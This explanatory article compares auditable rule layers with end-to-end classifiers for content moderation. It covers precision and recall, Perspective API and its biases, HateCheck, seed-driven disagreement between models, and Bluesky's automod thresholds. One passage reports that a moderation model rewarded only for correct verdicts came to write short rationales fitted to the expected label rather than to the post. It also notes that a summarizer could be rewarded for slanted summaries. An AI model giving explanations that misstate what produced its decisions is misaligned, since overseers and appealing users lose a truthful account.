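# Auditable Rule Layers and End-to-End Classifiers for AI Content Decisions

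## The two designs and how they are judged

Online platforms and chatbot operators use software to decide whether a post, an account or a generated answer breaks their rules, because staff could not review everything themselves. The software may delete the item, hide it, suspend the account behind it or pass the case to a human reviewer. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, a platform that restricts a user's content must give that user a statement of reasons explaining what it did and why. Online platforms also file these statements with the European Commission. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* records about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months and classes 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

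Engineers build these systems in two main ways. An end-to-end classifier is a single trained model that takes in content and outputs a verdict or score, with no readable step in between. In a hybrid system, trained models identify features, which are named properties of the content or account, such as "contains a threat". A rule layer, which is a set of explicit conditions in logic or code, then turns those features into a decision.

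In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, a Meta AI paper, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) describe the end-to-end classifier as the dominant design. They represent it as a single function that takes the content and the policy and returns 0 or 1. The model uses the same learned parameters to recognise what a picture shows and to determine whether the policy forbids it, so changing the policy means retraining the whole model, which they say typically takes weeks.

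### One policy, two systems

A small policy might call for removing threats of violence against an identifiable target, unless the author quotes them to condemn them. Real policies have a similar structure. Meta's *Violence and incitement* policy, for example, prohibits threats of violence against various targets but allows threats that people share to condemn them or to raise awareness.

Suppose someone posts "I'm waiting for Dana Hill outside the depot tonight and I'm going to break her legs." An end-to-end classifier gives the post 0.83. The operator has set the threshold, the score above which the system acts, at 0.80, so the system removes the post. The classifier was trained to give higher scores to posts resembling those that annotators had marked as violating. Its 0.83 need not mean an 83% chance of a violation, and nobody can split the score into a part for the threat and a part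 for the name.

The hybrid system asks for three features and applies one rule:

remove = threat AND target AND NOT exception

| Post | Threat | Target | Exception | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to break Dana Hill's legs tonight." | yes | yes | no | remove |
| "Somebody ought to get hurt over this." | yes | no | no | keep |
| "A man wrote to Dana Hill that he'd break her legs. Disgraceful." | yes | yes | yes | keep |
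| "Dana Hill murdered that song." | no | yes | no | keep |

Each yes-or-no answer usually comes from a trained model with its own threshold. The hybrid therefore still has opaque scores, three instead of the classifier's one, but each is named and measures something narrower.

Rule layers can have many more than three conditions. For veiled threats, Meta requires both a threat signal, such as a reference to a historical act of violence, and a contextual signal, such as a report from the target or the fact that the target is a child. In logical terms, the signals within each list are joined by OR, and the two lists are joined by AND.

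### From keyword lists to models that read the policy

The earliest automated moderation used only a rule layer. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) recount in *Policy-as-Prompt* that platforms began with keyword filters and with hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of banned files. The only feature a keyword list uses is whether a word appears. Anyone can read such a list, but a user can evade it with a small change of spelling. Similarly, early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, could display the chain of rules behind a diagnosis, but Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano note in *Symbols and Neurons* that such systems proved brittle in complex, noisy settings.

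Trained classifiers followed. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words lie close together, let software catch variations of a harmful phrase. Later models such as BERT represented each word in its context. Staff wrote guidelines, annotators labelled posts according to them, and engineers trained a model on the labels, so the policy now reached the model indirectly. Annotators disagreed, and Palla and colleagues point out that relabelling the old data was often impractical when the guidelines changed.

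A policy-reading model is a language model that receives the written policy at decision time along with an instruction to apply it. It combines features of both designs. Staff can read the policy and edit it without retraining anything, as in a rule layer, but the policy is applied inside the model, as in an end-to-end classifier. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) compared a legal logic tree with a prompt that described the same logic in prose, which he calls "a soft reasoning guide". A model with such a prompt can conclude that a post has no identifiable target and still output "remove", which code that computes an AND cannot do. Performance can also depend on how the prompt is formatted. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points changed how well models performed.

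Researchers have meanwhile moved back toward explicit logic. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that used symbols such as rules or logic to explain or constrain neural networks, and about 45% of these studies described hybrids.

### Precision, recall and rare violations

Two kinds of mistake matter here, the wrong flag and the missed violation, and each has its own measure. Precision is the share of flagged items that do break the policy. Recall is the share of policy-breaking items that the system flags. With TP for correct flags, FP for wrong flags and FN for missed violations:

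precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

Imagine 1,000 posts, of which 27 break the policy. A classifier with a recall of 0.90 catches about 24 of them. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also wrongly flags about 19 of the 973 harmless posts. Only about 24 of its 43 flags are correct, so its precision is about 0.56 and its F1 about 0.69, even though its recall and false-positive rate look respectable. Its accuracy, the share of all posts it gets right, is nearly 98%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 97.3%. This is why von Cossel treats precision and recall as his main measures and accuracy as a supplement.

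Many violations are rarer than 27 in 1,000. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. If 0.2% of posts broke a policy, the same classifier would flag 180 violating posts in every 100,000 and nearly 2,000 harmless ones, for a precision of about 0.08. Meta reports an enforcement precision of around 91% on Facebook. To reach that precision at a prevalence of 0.2% and a recall of 0.90, a system could flag only about one harmless post in 5,600. This estimate is rough because the 91% is an average, not a figure for violent content alone.

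The error rate depends on whether wrong removals are counted as a share of removals or of all content. A precision of 91% means that about nine in a hundred removals are wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. Both figures can describe the same system, because most content is harmless and stays up. Even a rate below 0.1% could mean nearly 100 million wrong removals per 100 billion items.

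All these measures require someone, usually human moderators, to label which posts break the policy. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) questions the use of these labels as the standard. Moderators settle ambiguous cases using context as well as the written rules, so scoring a system against their labels can count a decision as an error even when it follows from the rule as written. This problem is most serious for rule layers, because their main appeal is that they follow the rules.

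### What AND, OR and NOT do to errors

A hybrid system's final error rate depends on how the rule combines the features. Suppose that on posts that break the example policy, the models classify each of the three features correctly 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The system removes a post only if all three classifications are right, so recall is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. With ten such conditions, it would be about 0.60. In discussing his own logic tree, von Cossel acknowledges that missing one mandatory element makes the whole finding fail, whereas a neural network can tolerate a partial mistake through soft weighting. An end-to-end classifier may still give a score of 0.83 to a post with a doubtful target because the threat is so plain.

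Combining conditions with AND lowers recall but can raise precision. The system removes a harmless post that contains neither a threat nor a target only if two models err at once. If each model errs on 5% of such posts and the errors are independent, both err on only 0.25% of them. A post that quotes a threat in order to condemn it meets every condition but one, so a single error is enough to remove it.

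OR has the opposite effect. If the rule accepts either an explicit or a veiled threat and a post contains both, two detectors that each miss 5% of the threats they look for will both miss only 0.25% of such posts. But their false alarms add up, so two detectors that each wrongly fire on 2% of harmless posts will together fire on nearly 4%.

Putting NOT before a feature swaps the two kinds of mistake. If a model wrongly detects condemnation, the rule lets a real threat through, and if the model misses condemnation, the rule removes a post that objects to a threat. Condemnation is hard to detect. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models could distinguish hateful or false language in use from the same language mentioned in replies that refute it. GPT-4, the most accurate model they tried, mistook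 mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. Those models are old now, and newer ones may well do better, but the task is hard partly because people arguing online often leave out quotation marks.

This arithmetic assumes that the models' errors are independent, and that assumption is weak. Recall in the three-model example is 0.85 if the models never err on the same post, because their misses add up to 15%, and 0.95 if they always err on the same posts, because their misses overlap completely. Correlated errors can therefore help an AND catch violations. But they also weaken its protection of harmless posts, because the chance that two models misread the same post can rise from 0.25% to as much as 5%. In an OR, correlated errors can make the second detector useless as a backup.

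Errors are likely to be somewhat correlated when one language model supplies every feature, because the same sarcasm or slang can cause several wrong answers. Gligorić and colleagues found such a pattern in GPT-4, which classified as harmful 16% of the refuting replies where it had also confused mention with use, and under 5% of those where it had not. Multiplying the error rates of separate features therefore gives only a first estimate, and the operator has to test the assembled system.

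### Readable rules and what they leave out

People who call a system "transparent" or "explainable" often conflate four things: readable rules, readable features, a true account of what caused a decision, and a right to challenge it. A system can have any one of these without the others.

Anyone can read the rule "threat AND target AND NOT exception" and object that it is too narrow. The rule "remove if the risk score exceeds 0.80" is just as readable, but its only feature is an unexplained number. Other systems report well-named features but combine them using weights that outsiders can't inspect. A concept bottleneck, a model that must first predict human-readable concepts and then decide from those alone, guarantees named features but not a simple rule. A readable name also doesn't prove that a feature measures what it is named for, since a "threat" detector may in practice respond to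 swearing.

A true account of what caused a decision is harder to get. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the decision and may not describe its cause. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single case. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between such an approximation and the real computation the fidelity gap. A hybrid system's log has no such gap at its last step, because it records the rule that ran, but explanations of how each feature was produced still have one.

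In the system Ahmed and colleagues built to detect misleading advertisements, one model writes a summary of the advertisement and its landing page, and a second model, which never receives the images, judges the summary against the policy. The system outperformed an end-to-end classifier, so including a readable intermediate step did not reduce accuracy on this task. The summary accurately records the evidence the second model had, but it may not describe the advertisement accurately, because training rewards the first model when the verdict is correct, and a slanted summary can lead to a correct verdict.

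Auditability is how far someone other than the builder can check why decisions were made and whether they follow the stated policy. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) ties it to the availability, accessibility and traceability of data, decisions and processes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), writing about AI agents, calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify decisions afterwards. An opaque classifier can still be partly audited. The method in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) needs only logged decisions, labels marking them right or wrong, and a division of the content by language group. The auditor computes each group's error rates and tests whether the largest difference is statistically significant. This can expose unequal treatment without access to the model's internals, but it cannot establish whether the classifier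 removed Dana Hill's defender for making a threat or for using the word "legs".

Contestability is how far an affected person can identify, dispute and reverse the ground of a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it by the information a person needs to demand that a decision be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which is advice on getting a different result next time. "Your post would have stayed up without the word 'break'" is recourse, because it helps the author rephrase but gives no reason to think the removal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion about the standard post-hoc methods, which in their analysis can reveal only that the model errs somewhere near the case in question. An incorrect feature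 value is much better evidence. If the notice reads "exception: no" and the author was plainly quoting the threat to condemn it, she can point to the mistake, and correcting it reverses the decision. If the notice gives just a score of 0.83, she can say only that the result is wrong.

A user may still win a challenge to a classifier's decision, because a reviewer can restore a post without learning why the classifier scored it as it did. The right to challenge comes from law or from the platform's own procedures. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

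## Trained toxicity classifiers: Perspective and its successors

Perspective is a free service that scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and it became the classic end-to-end classifier. A publisher sends a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports almost two billion requests a day from more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages. Perspective helped the New York Times triple the number of articles open to comments.

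Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced, and it offers customers no direct help in moving elsewhere. Users of Discourse, which is forum software, have recommended general language models to one another as a replacement. Other candidates include Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, and OpenAI's moderation service.

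Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Their verdict is harsh, but they note that Jigsaw published far more about its model than its competitors did about theirs, so Perspective's long list of known faults doesn't make it worse than the tools nobody could inspect.

### From raters' answers to a score

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Between 3 and 10 paid raters judged each training comment, according to ModsysML's *Google*, a web page that reproduces Perspective's documentation. The label is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic is labeled 0.6.

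The choice of raters and the instructions they receive both affect the labels. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, with other factors held constant. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likelihood that someone will leave the discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the raters' instructions accepted either one. A customer could not have learned this from the definition alone.

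*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that Jigsaw deployed for ten languages in December 2021. The model first learned to fill in missing stretches of text from ordinary web pages and about 4.6 billion forum messages and comments. It was then trained on 38 million labelled records until its outputs came close to the raters' labels. It takes in raw bytes instead of words from a fixed vocabulary, which helps it handle misspellings and text that mixes languages. Jigsaw published one-sentence definitions of attributes such as "insult", but the model contains no written rules for recognising them.

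The resulting score is easy to misread. Perspective's documentation explains 0.9 as meaning that nine people in ten would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless. Suppose the score s were a perfect probability on that balanced set. On a forum where a share p of comments is toxic, and where toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the set, the odds that a comment is toxic would be:

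odds = s / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

With s = 0.9 and p = 0.02, the odds are 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. On a forum where half the comments are abusive, the same score would give a probability of 90%.

Each customer picks its own threshold. The documentation suggests that a site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest, while a large team might review every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a default threshold of 0.8 in its commenting software. A comment that scores higher triggers a warning, and the author may rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, a moderator decides. Jigsaw never intended Perspective for fully automated moderation, or for judging the person behind a comment. The second limit matters where platforms ban whole accounts.

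Retraining a classifier can change which texts cross a fixed threshold, and Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a full record of changes. When researchers rescored the unchanged prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test set, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

### The case for a single trained model

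The first advantages of these classifiers are low cost and speed. Lees and colleagues measured a median response time of 45 milliseconds for a small version of their model, at 1,000 requests a second on a single chip. A site can therefore score every comment before it appears and warn the author in time to rewrite it.

The deployed model was also accurate by the usual measure, AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It reached 0.977 on English comments from Perspective's own traffic. This figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes research in which the reported AUC of toxicity models fell from 0.95 to at most 0.73 once the researchers accounted for disagreement among human annotators.

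A trained model can also use cues that no rule author thought to list. On comments that mixed two or more languages, the new model's AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the older Perspective. After further training on hateful uses of emoji, it correctly classified 90.8% of a dedicated test set, beating a specialist English-only model. But the learned cues also have gaps. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that its testers replaced the "d" in "stupid" with a lookalike Roman numeral and got a score of only 24% for "Your comment is stupid and wrong."

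The best argument for trained classifiers over a rule layer is their tolerance for partial evidence, which von Cossel acknowledges in neural networks. A rule that requires scores of at least 0.5 for both threat and target leaves up a post that scores 0.99 for threat and 0.45 for target. The simplest kind of trained classifier adds or subtracts points for each cue and acts on the total, so strong evidence of a threat can make up for weaker evidence of a target. Neural networks combine cues in more complicated ways, but they can make the same trade-off.

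This strength can also make exceptions less reliable. In a rule layer, "AND NOT exception" is a veto that no amount of violent language can outweigh. In a model that adds up points, a phrase such as "it is disgraceful to say" may subtract too little to change the decision. A network can learn to treat such phrases as a veto, but only if its training data lead it to do so, and the tests below suggest that for a long time they did not.

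### Training with fewer labels

Collecting labels is the slow part of this design. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta describe the usual process. Policy staff label a few hundred examples, spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, and then get a few hundred labels a week from them. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months.

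Their alternative is reinforcement learning. In ordinary supervised training, engineers adjust a model to reproduce the correct answer for each example. Here the model instead generates several attempts at the same case, each with reasoning and a verdict, and an algorithm strengthens the attempts that earn more than the group's average reward:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

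If one of four attempts is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the verdicts.

Liu and colleagues tested this approach on three of Meta's own moderation tasks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model. With a few hundred examples (661 for one task, 200 for another), it often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands. They describe this as a more than tenfold reduction in training data.

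The hundredfold figure depends on a further step. They switched to a different base model, Qwen3 8B, sampled six answers from it for each of 677 labelled examples from one task, and kept the 61 examples on which the answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full set. Multiplying this elevenfold reduction by the earlier tenfold one gives roughly a hundred, but the two comparisons used different base models, and the second covers only one task. The tenfold saving has much firmer support. The filtering method is still promising, because disagreement among a model's answers can be measured before anyone labels anything, so an operator could pay experts to label only the posts on which the answers disagree.

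The method saves labels but needs many attempts per example. On one task, recall at 90% precision was 0.17 with 8 attempts and 0.65 with 64. The method also doesn't guarantee an accurate classifier. In another experiment on the same task, the best version of Qwen3 8B had a precision of 0.54, so nearly half its flags were wrong. Like the policy-reading models, these models receive the written policy in their prompt, but training on verdicts still shapes how they apply it.

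### HateCheck and the harmless post that looks hateful

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses 3,728 short English sentences to look for systematic failures that average accuracy can hide. To choose the tests, the researchers interviewed 21 staff members of organisations that work on online hate and reviewed earlier research. Eighteen of the 29 tests use different kinds of hateful sentence, and the other eleven use harmless sentences made to resemble the hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every sentence, and the researchers dropped any sentence on which the annotators did not agree almost unanimously.

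Perspective flagged 89.5% of the hateful sentences, including 85% of those that only implied contempt and between 68% and 89% of those with altered spelling. These results support much of the case for the design. But Perspective cleared only 48.2% of the harmless sentences, and only about five of the 133 that negated a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) applied *HateCheck* to three language models and averaged the results over several definitions of hate speech. The table shows the share of harmless sentences that each system classified correctly.

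| Harmless sentence | Perspective, 2020 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negates a hateful statement | 4% | 63% | over 76% | 78% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | 28% | 29% | over 76% | 52% |
| Quotes hate to denounce it | 16% | 6% | 23% | 15% |
| Denounces hate by referring to it | 18% | 20% | 58% | 31% |

Results on negation improved greatly, but results on quoted counter-speech hardly improved, which fits GPT-4's trouble telling use from mention. The comparison is a little unfair to Perspective, because Röttger and colleagues applied a cutoff of 0.5 to its "identity attack" score and many customers set a higher one. The three language models are also old by now. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) ran *HateCheck* on four newer ones, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and still reports that what such classifiers measure can shift with the group a sentence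 names.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended most of *HateCheck*'s tests to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs, which often have no direct equivalent in other languages. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited commercial moderation services and found that they both wrongly flagged speech and missed hate. *HateCheck* notes that a good score doesn't prove a classifier works well, since passing a test rules out only one particular weakness in short, artificial sentences.

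### Dialect, identity and language

Perspective gave disproportionately high toxicity scores to African-American English, according to the studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, and academic classifiers had the same bias. The bias may come from the training labels. If raters call more comments toxic when they contain certain spellings or phrases, the model learns to treat those features as evidence of toxicity, even where they are just how some people write.

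The same thing happened with the names of groups. In Jigsaw's early tests, the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training data, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the classifier learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Checking individual labels hadn't revealed this imbalance, because it could exist even if every label was correct.

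Later models did better on identity terms. On a public test that compares accuracy across comments about eight groups, Lees and colleagues reported a gap of 11.6 percentage points between the average and the worst group, compared with 19.9 and 36.2 for earlier models. But in Japanese and Korean, harmless sentences containing a word for "homosexual" still scored higher than toxic sentences without it at least half the time.

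Progress on dialect is less evident. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models treat reclaimed slurs, cites research that found language models biased against gender-queer dialect. The older bias may also have passed to language models, because Google and DeepMind used Perspective to filter toxic text out of training data. Such filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African-American English, which can leave the resulting models worse at understanding it.

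Differences between languages can be larger still. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Meta had the opposite problem in Arabic, where it removed too much harmless content. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites an error rate for terrorism detection from the internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked, which it dates to 2020. According to press reports on the documents, the algorithms wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This figure is probably the share of removals that were wrong, not the share of all harmless Arabic posts that Meta removed, which would put precision at 23%. Meta's current average of about 91% on Facebook covers all languages and policies, so it doesn't show how far the Arabic system has improved.

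### Equally accurate models that disagree

The failures described so far all have a pattern that an operator could in principle train against. Predictive multiplicity, where models that are equally accurate on average give different verdicts on the same post, is harder to deal with.

For *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues trained one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that made at most 1.6% more training errors than a well-regarded public model, so an operator would have had little reason to prefer any of them. At least two of the 35 classified the same post differently on about 30% of the test posts. The share was 38% for posts about race and 20% for posts tagged as misogynistic or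 misandrist.

The 30% figure can overstate disagreement because it counts a post even if only one model dissents. Gomez and colleagues therefore also measured pairwise disagreement, the share of all pairs of models that conflict on a post. With 35 models, it is about 6% if one dissents and about 51% if they split 17 to 18. Several of the datasets were chosen for their difficulty, so ordinary comments would probably produce fewer conflicts. But the models also often disagreed about posts on which human annotators had been unanimous, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the conflicts.

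They compare such a system to a judge who flips a coin. An operator could reply that the system flips the coin only once, during training, and then always gives the same post the same verdict. Human moderators also disagree with one another. Still, a user whose post is removed because of the random seed has lost it for a reason found in no policy, and cannot find this out, because multiplicity becomes visible only when someone compares several models.

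Newer models can give different answers to the same input without any retraining. In the Meta experiment, six sampled answers from one model conflicted on 61 of 677 examples, about 9%. Averaging several answers helped, and Liu and colleagues found little further gain beyond four. A hybrid system has the same problem, because its feature models also depend on random seeds, but its log would show which feature had changed.

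### What an outsider can and cannot check

An auditor who can query a classifier can learn a lot about it without inspecting its internals. She can send in test sentences, as Röttger and colleagues did, or compare error rates across groups if she has reliable labels. She can also change one word at a time. If "A man wrote to Dana Hill that he'd break her legs. Disgraceful." gets 0.83 with or without the last word, the condemnation didn't affect the score.

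No one can point to the policy clause that the system applied, because it did not apply one. Perspective returned separate scores for attributes such as "insult" and "threat", and it could score each sentence of a longer comment. These scores help narrow down the problem but do not identify a clause.

Post-hoc explanation methods estimate how much each word contributed to a classifier's score. A saliency map colours each word according to how strongly a small change in its numerical representation would alter the score. Deletion methods remove a word and record how far the score falls. SHAP averages a word's effect over all combinations of the other words.

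These methods can explain the same decision differently. If a comment contains two insults, either of which is enough for a score of 0.9, and the rest of the comment would score 0, a deletion method assigns each insult an importance of zero because removing one leaves the score unchanged. SHAP assigns each 0.45. Both calculations are correct, but deletion measures the effect of removing one insult from the full comment, while SHAP averages the effect of adding it to different combinations of the other words.

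Even a perfect map would not show how the classifier's decision relates to the policy. If "break" and "legs" are highlighted in the post about Dana Hill, the classifier may have detected a threat and missed the exception, or it may just react to violent words. An author who wants to appeal needs to know which. The map still helps with debugging, since an engineer who finds "gay" highlighted in a harmless sentence knows where to look. Some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start.

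Language models can write out their reasons in full sentences. But when Liu and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the model increasingly produced rationales fitted to the expected label, with little grounding in the post. Measured factual errors also fell, mostly because shorter explanations contain fewer claims to get wrong. Adding a reward for sound reasoning, as judged by another language model, raised F1 on one task from 0.49 to 0.61. However, a rationale that scores well with the judge may still misdescribe what produced the decision.

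Outside researchers won't be able to run new tests on Perspective after 31 December. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which researchers can still use to compare groups and languages. But they won't be able to change a word in a sentence and score it again.

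## Bluesky: public threshold rules on top of an image classifier

Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, is unusually open to outside testing. It publishes one stream of all posts and another of all the moderation labels it applies. In April 2024 it also released the source code of automod, a rule engine that turns image scores into labels. In this very simple hybrid system, a classifier from Hive, a company that sells moderation software, produces the scores, and automod compares them with fixed thresholds.

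*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited the labels from 2025 and recovered about 10.7 million labels on posts, 69% of which were "porn". A label usually changes how a post appears rather than removing it. By default the app hides porn, covers self-harm images with a warning and leaves nudity visible, and users can change these settings.

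### From scores to a label

When a user posts an image, Bluesky sends it to Hive and gets back scores for 128 classes, which Hive groups into 54 "heads". The scores within each head add up to 1. For example, the blood head in Hive's *Visual Moderation* has the classes "very bloody", "a little bloody", "other blood" (such as fake or animated blood) and "no blood". The heads work independently, so one image can score near 1 for both blood and self-harm.

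Automod uses only 16 of the 128 classes. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, list the conditions for the five automatic labels, which come down to this:

| Label | Classes that trigger it |
|---|---|
| self-harm | self-harm |
| graphic-media | very bloody OR human corpse OR hanging |
| porn | sexual activity OR photorealistic explicit content OR one of a few combinations |
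| sexual | hidden or implied sexual activity OR sex toy OR underwear |
| nudity | male nudity OR female nudity OR undressed |

Each class has its own threshold, such as 0.90 for sexual activity, 0.96 for self-harm and 0.98 for underwear. Automod checks for porn first, then sexual content, then nudity.

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a forearm with fresh cuts. Hive's self-harm head returns 0.97 for self-harm, and its blood head returns 0.30 for "very bloody" and 0.60 for "a little bloody". Automod adds the self-harm label because 0.97 is above the 0.96 threshold. It does not add the graphic-media label because 0.30 is too low and no rule uses the "a little bloody" score. The self-harm label enters the public stream, typically about ten seconds after the post, and the app puts a warning over the picture. If Hive had returned 0.95 for self-harm and the same blood scores, automod would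 have added no label, because blood scores don't count toward the self-harm threshold.

The code also makes an exception for new accounts. If the profile of an account less than two days old gets a "sexual" result, the copy of automod in *fork of indigo with slightly nicer lexgen* reports it to a human moderator instead of labeling it automatically. The change history shows the lines Bluesky added to make this change. Jigsaw never published a full change history for Perspective.

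### How far an outsider can check

Anyone who reads the rules can see that 112 of Hive's classes never affect a label. An outsider can also rerun the system. Singh and colleagues took 336 single-image posts that carried automatic labels, sent the images to Hive and applied the public rules to the scores. The rules flagged 311 of the 336 posts, or 92.6%.

That is a good match, but the public rules did less well in a second test. For each of the 336 posts, the researchers found a similar image that Bluesky had not labelled, and the rules flagged 47 of these images. If Bluesky had applied the same rules to the same scores, the number should have been close to zero. Some of the gap may arise because Hive gives developers a different version of its service from the one it sells to large customers. Bluesky may also have changed its rules. The notes in Bluesky's *hepa (indigo edition)*, the program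 that runs automod, describe the version Bluesky uses as "similar, but a private fork to protect methods and mechanisms".

The public rules may also be out of date. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* calls automod Bluesky's "prior rules engine" and quotes an engineer who moved the rules to Osprey, a newer engine. The current documentation in atproto's *Moderation* doesn't mention automod. The public code is still the best available guide to how Bluesky labels images, but it can't prove which rule Bluesky applied to a particular post.

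Outsiders can't inspect how Hive's model arrives at a score, though Hive publishes fairly detailed descriptions of what each class covers and lets them test up to 100 images a day on a developer account. A correct rule still gives a wrong label when the score is wrong. Among the posts labelled self-harm, Singh and colleagues found a group that shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of slavery from history. If automod added those labels, as it probably did, the rule worked as written and the classifier wrongly scored the scars as self-harm.

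An author who gets that label can object specifically that the man did not injure himself. But the public label leaves out the score, and when several classes can trigger a label, as with "sexual", it doesn't show which one did. Singh and colleagues counted more than 200,000 label reversals on Bluesky posts, with a median time from post to reversal of 21 hours for self-harm and 3.4 days for "sexual". Bluesky has a separate label for sexual drawings and cartoons, and has mostly applied it after users appealed against the software's classification of their art.

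Bluesky hasn't published a justification for its thresholds. Hive suggests that platforms start at about 0.90 and then test other values on a representative sample of their own content. Bluesky probably wanted fewer false alarms for the classes where Automod uses 0.96 or 0.98. But an outsider can't judge whether 0.96 is better than 0.85 without knowing how many harmful and harmless images score between the two, and Bluesky hasn't published those counts.

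### ModerationBench

Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench, published in September 2026, to compare Bluesky's deployed system with policy-reading models. It contains four sets of 1,000 posts.

| Set | How the researchers chose it | Judged violating | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Equal numbers from each month, March to December 2025 | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | Labelled posts, spread evenly over nine labels | 83.7% | 100% |
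| Near-moderated | The unlabelled post most similar to each moderated post | 34.6% | 0% |
| Safe | Verified accounts of news, science, academic, government and non-profit organisations | 0% | 0% |

To find the near-moderated posts, they searched 40 million posts for the closest matches, using embeddings of each post's text and image.

Two of the paper's authors judged every post. They first labelled 100 posts as a pilot, discussed their disagreements and wrote shared decision rules. A third author settled the disputes that remained. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But that figure covers the whole benchmark, including the safe set, on which they never disagreed. On the random posts, they initially disagreed about 31, more than the 27 they finally judged violating, so the ground truth for rare violations is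 less reliable than the kappa suggests. The authors acknowledge that they lack judgments from expert moderators.

The annotators also saw each post in isolation, whereas Bluesky's moderators may have seen the conversation around it. Singh and colleagues report that annotators agreed with 90.9% of Bluesky's labels on posts that started a thread, but only 71.5% on replies. For "rude", where nearly all the sampled posts were replies, agreement was 51%. Some of those labels were surely wrong, but a remark that looks harmless alone can be an insult in context. The policy-reading models were also given each post in isolation and used the same label definitions as the annotators, which probably helped them in the comparison.

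### Three flags against twenty-nine

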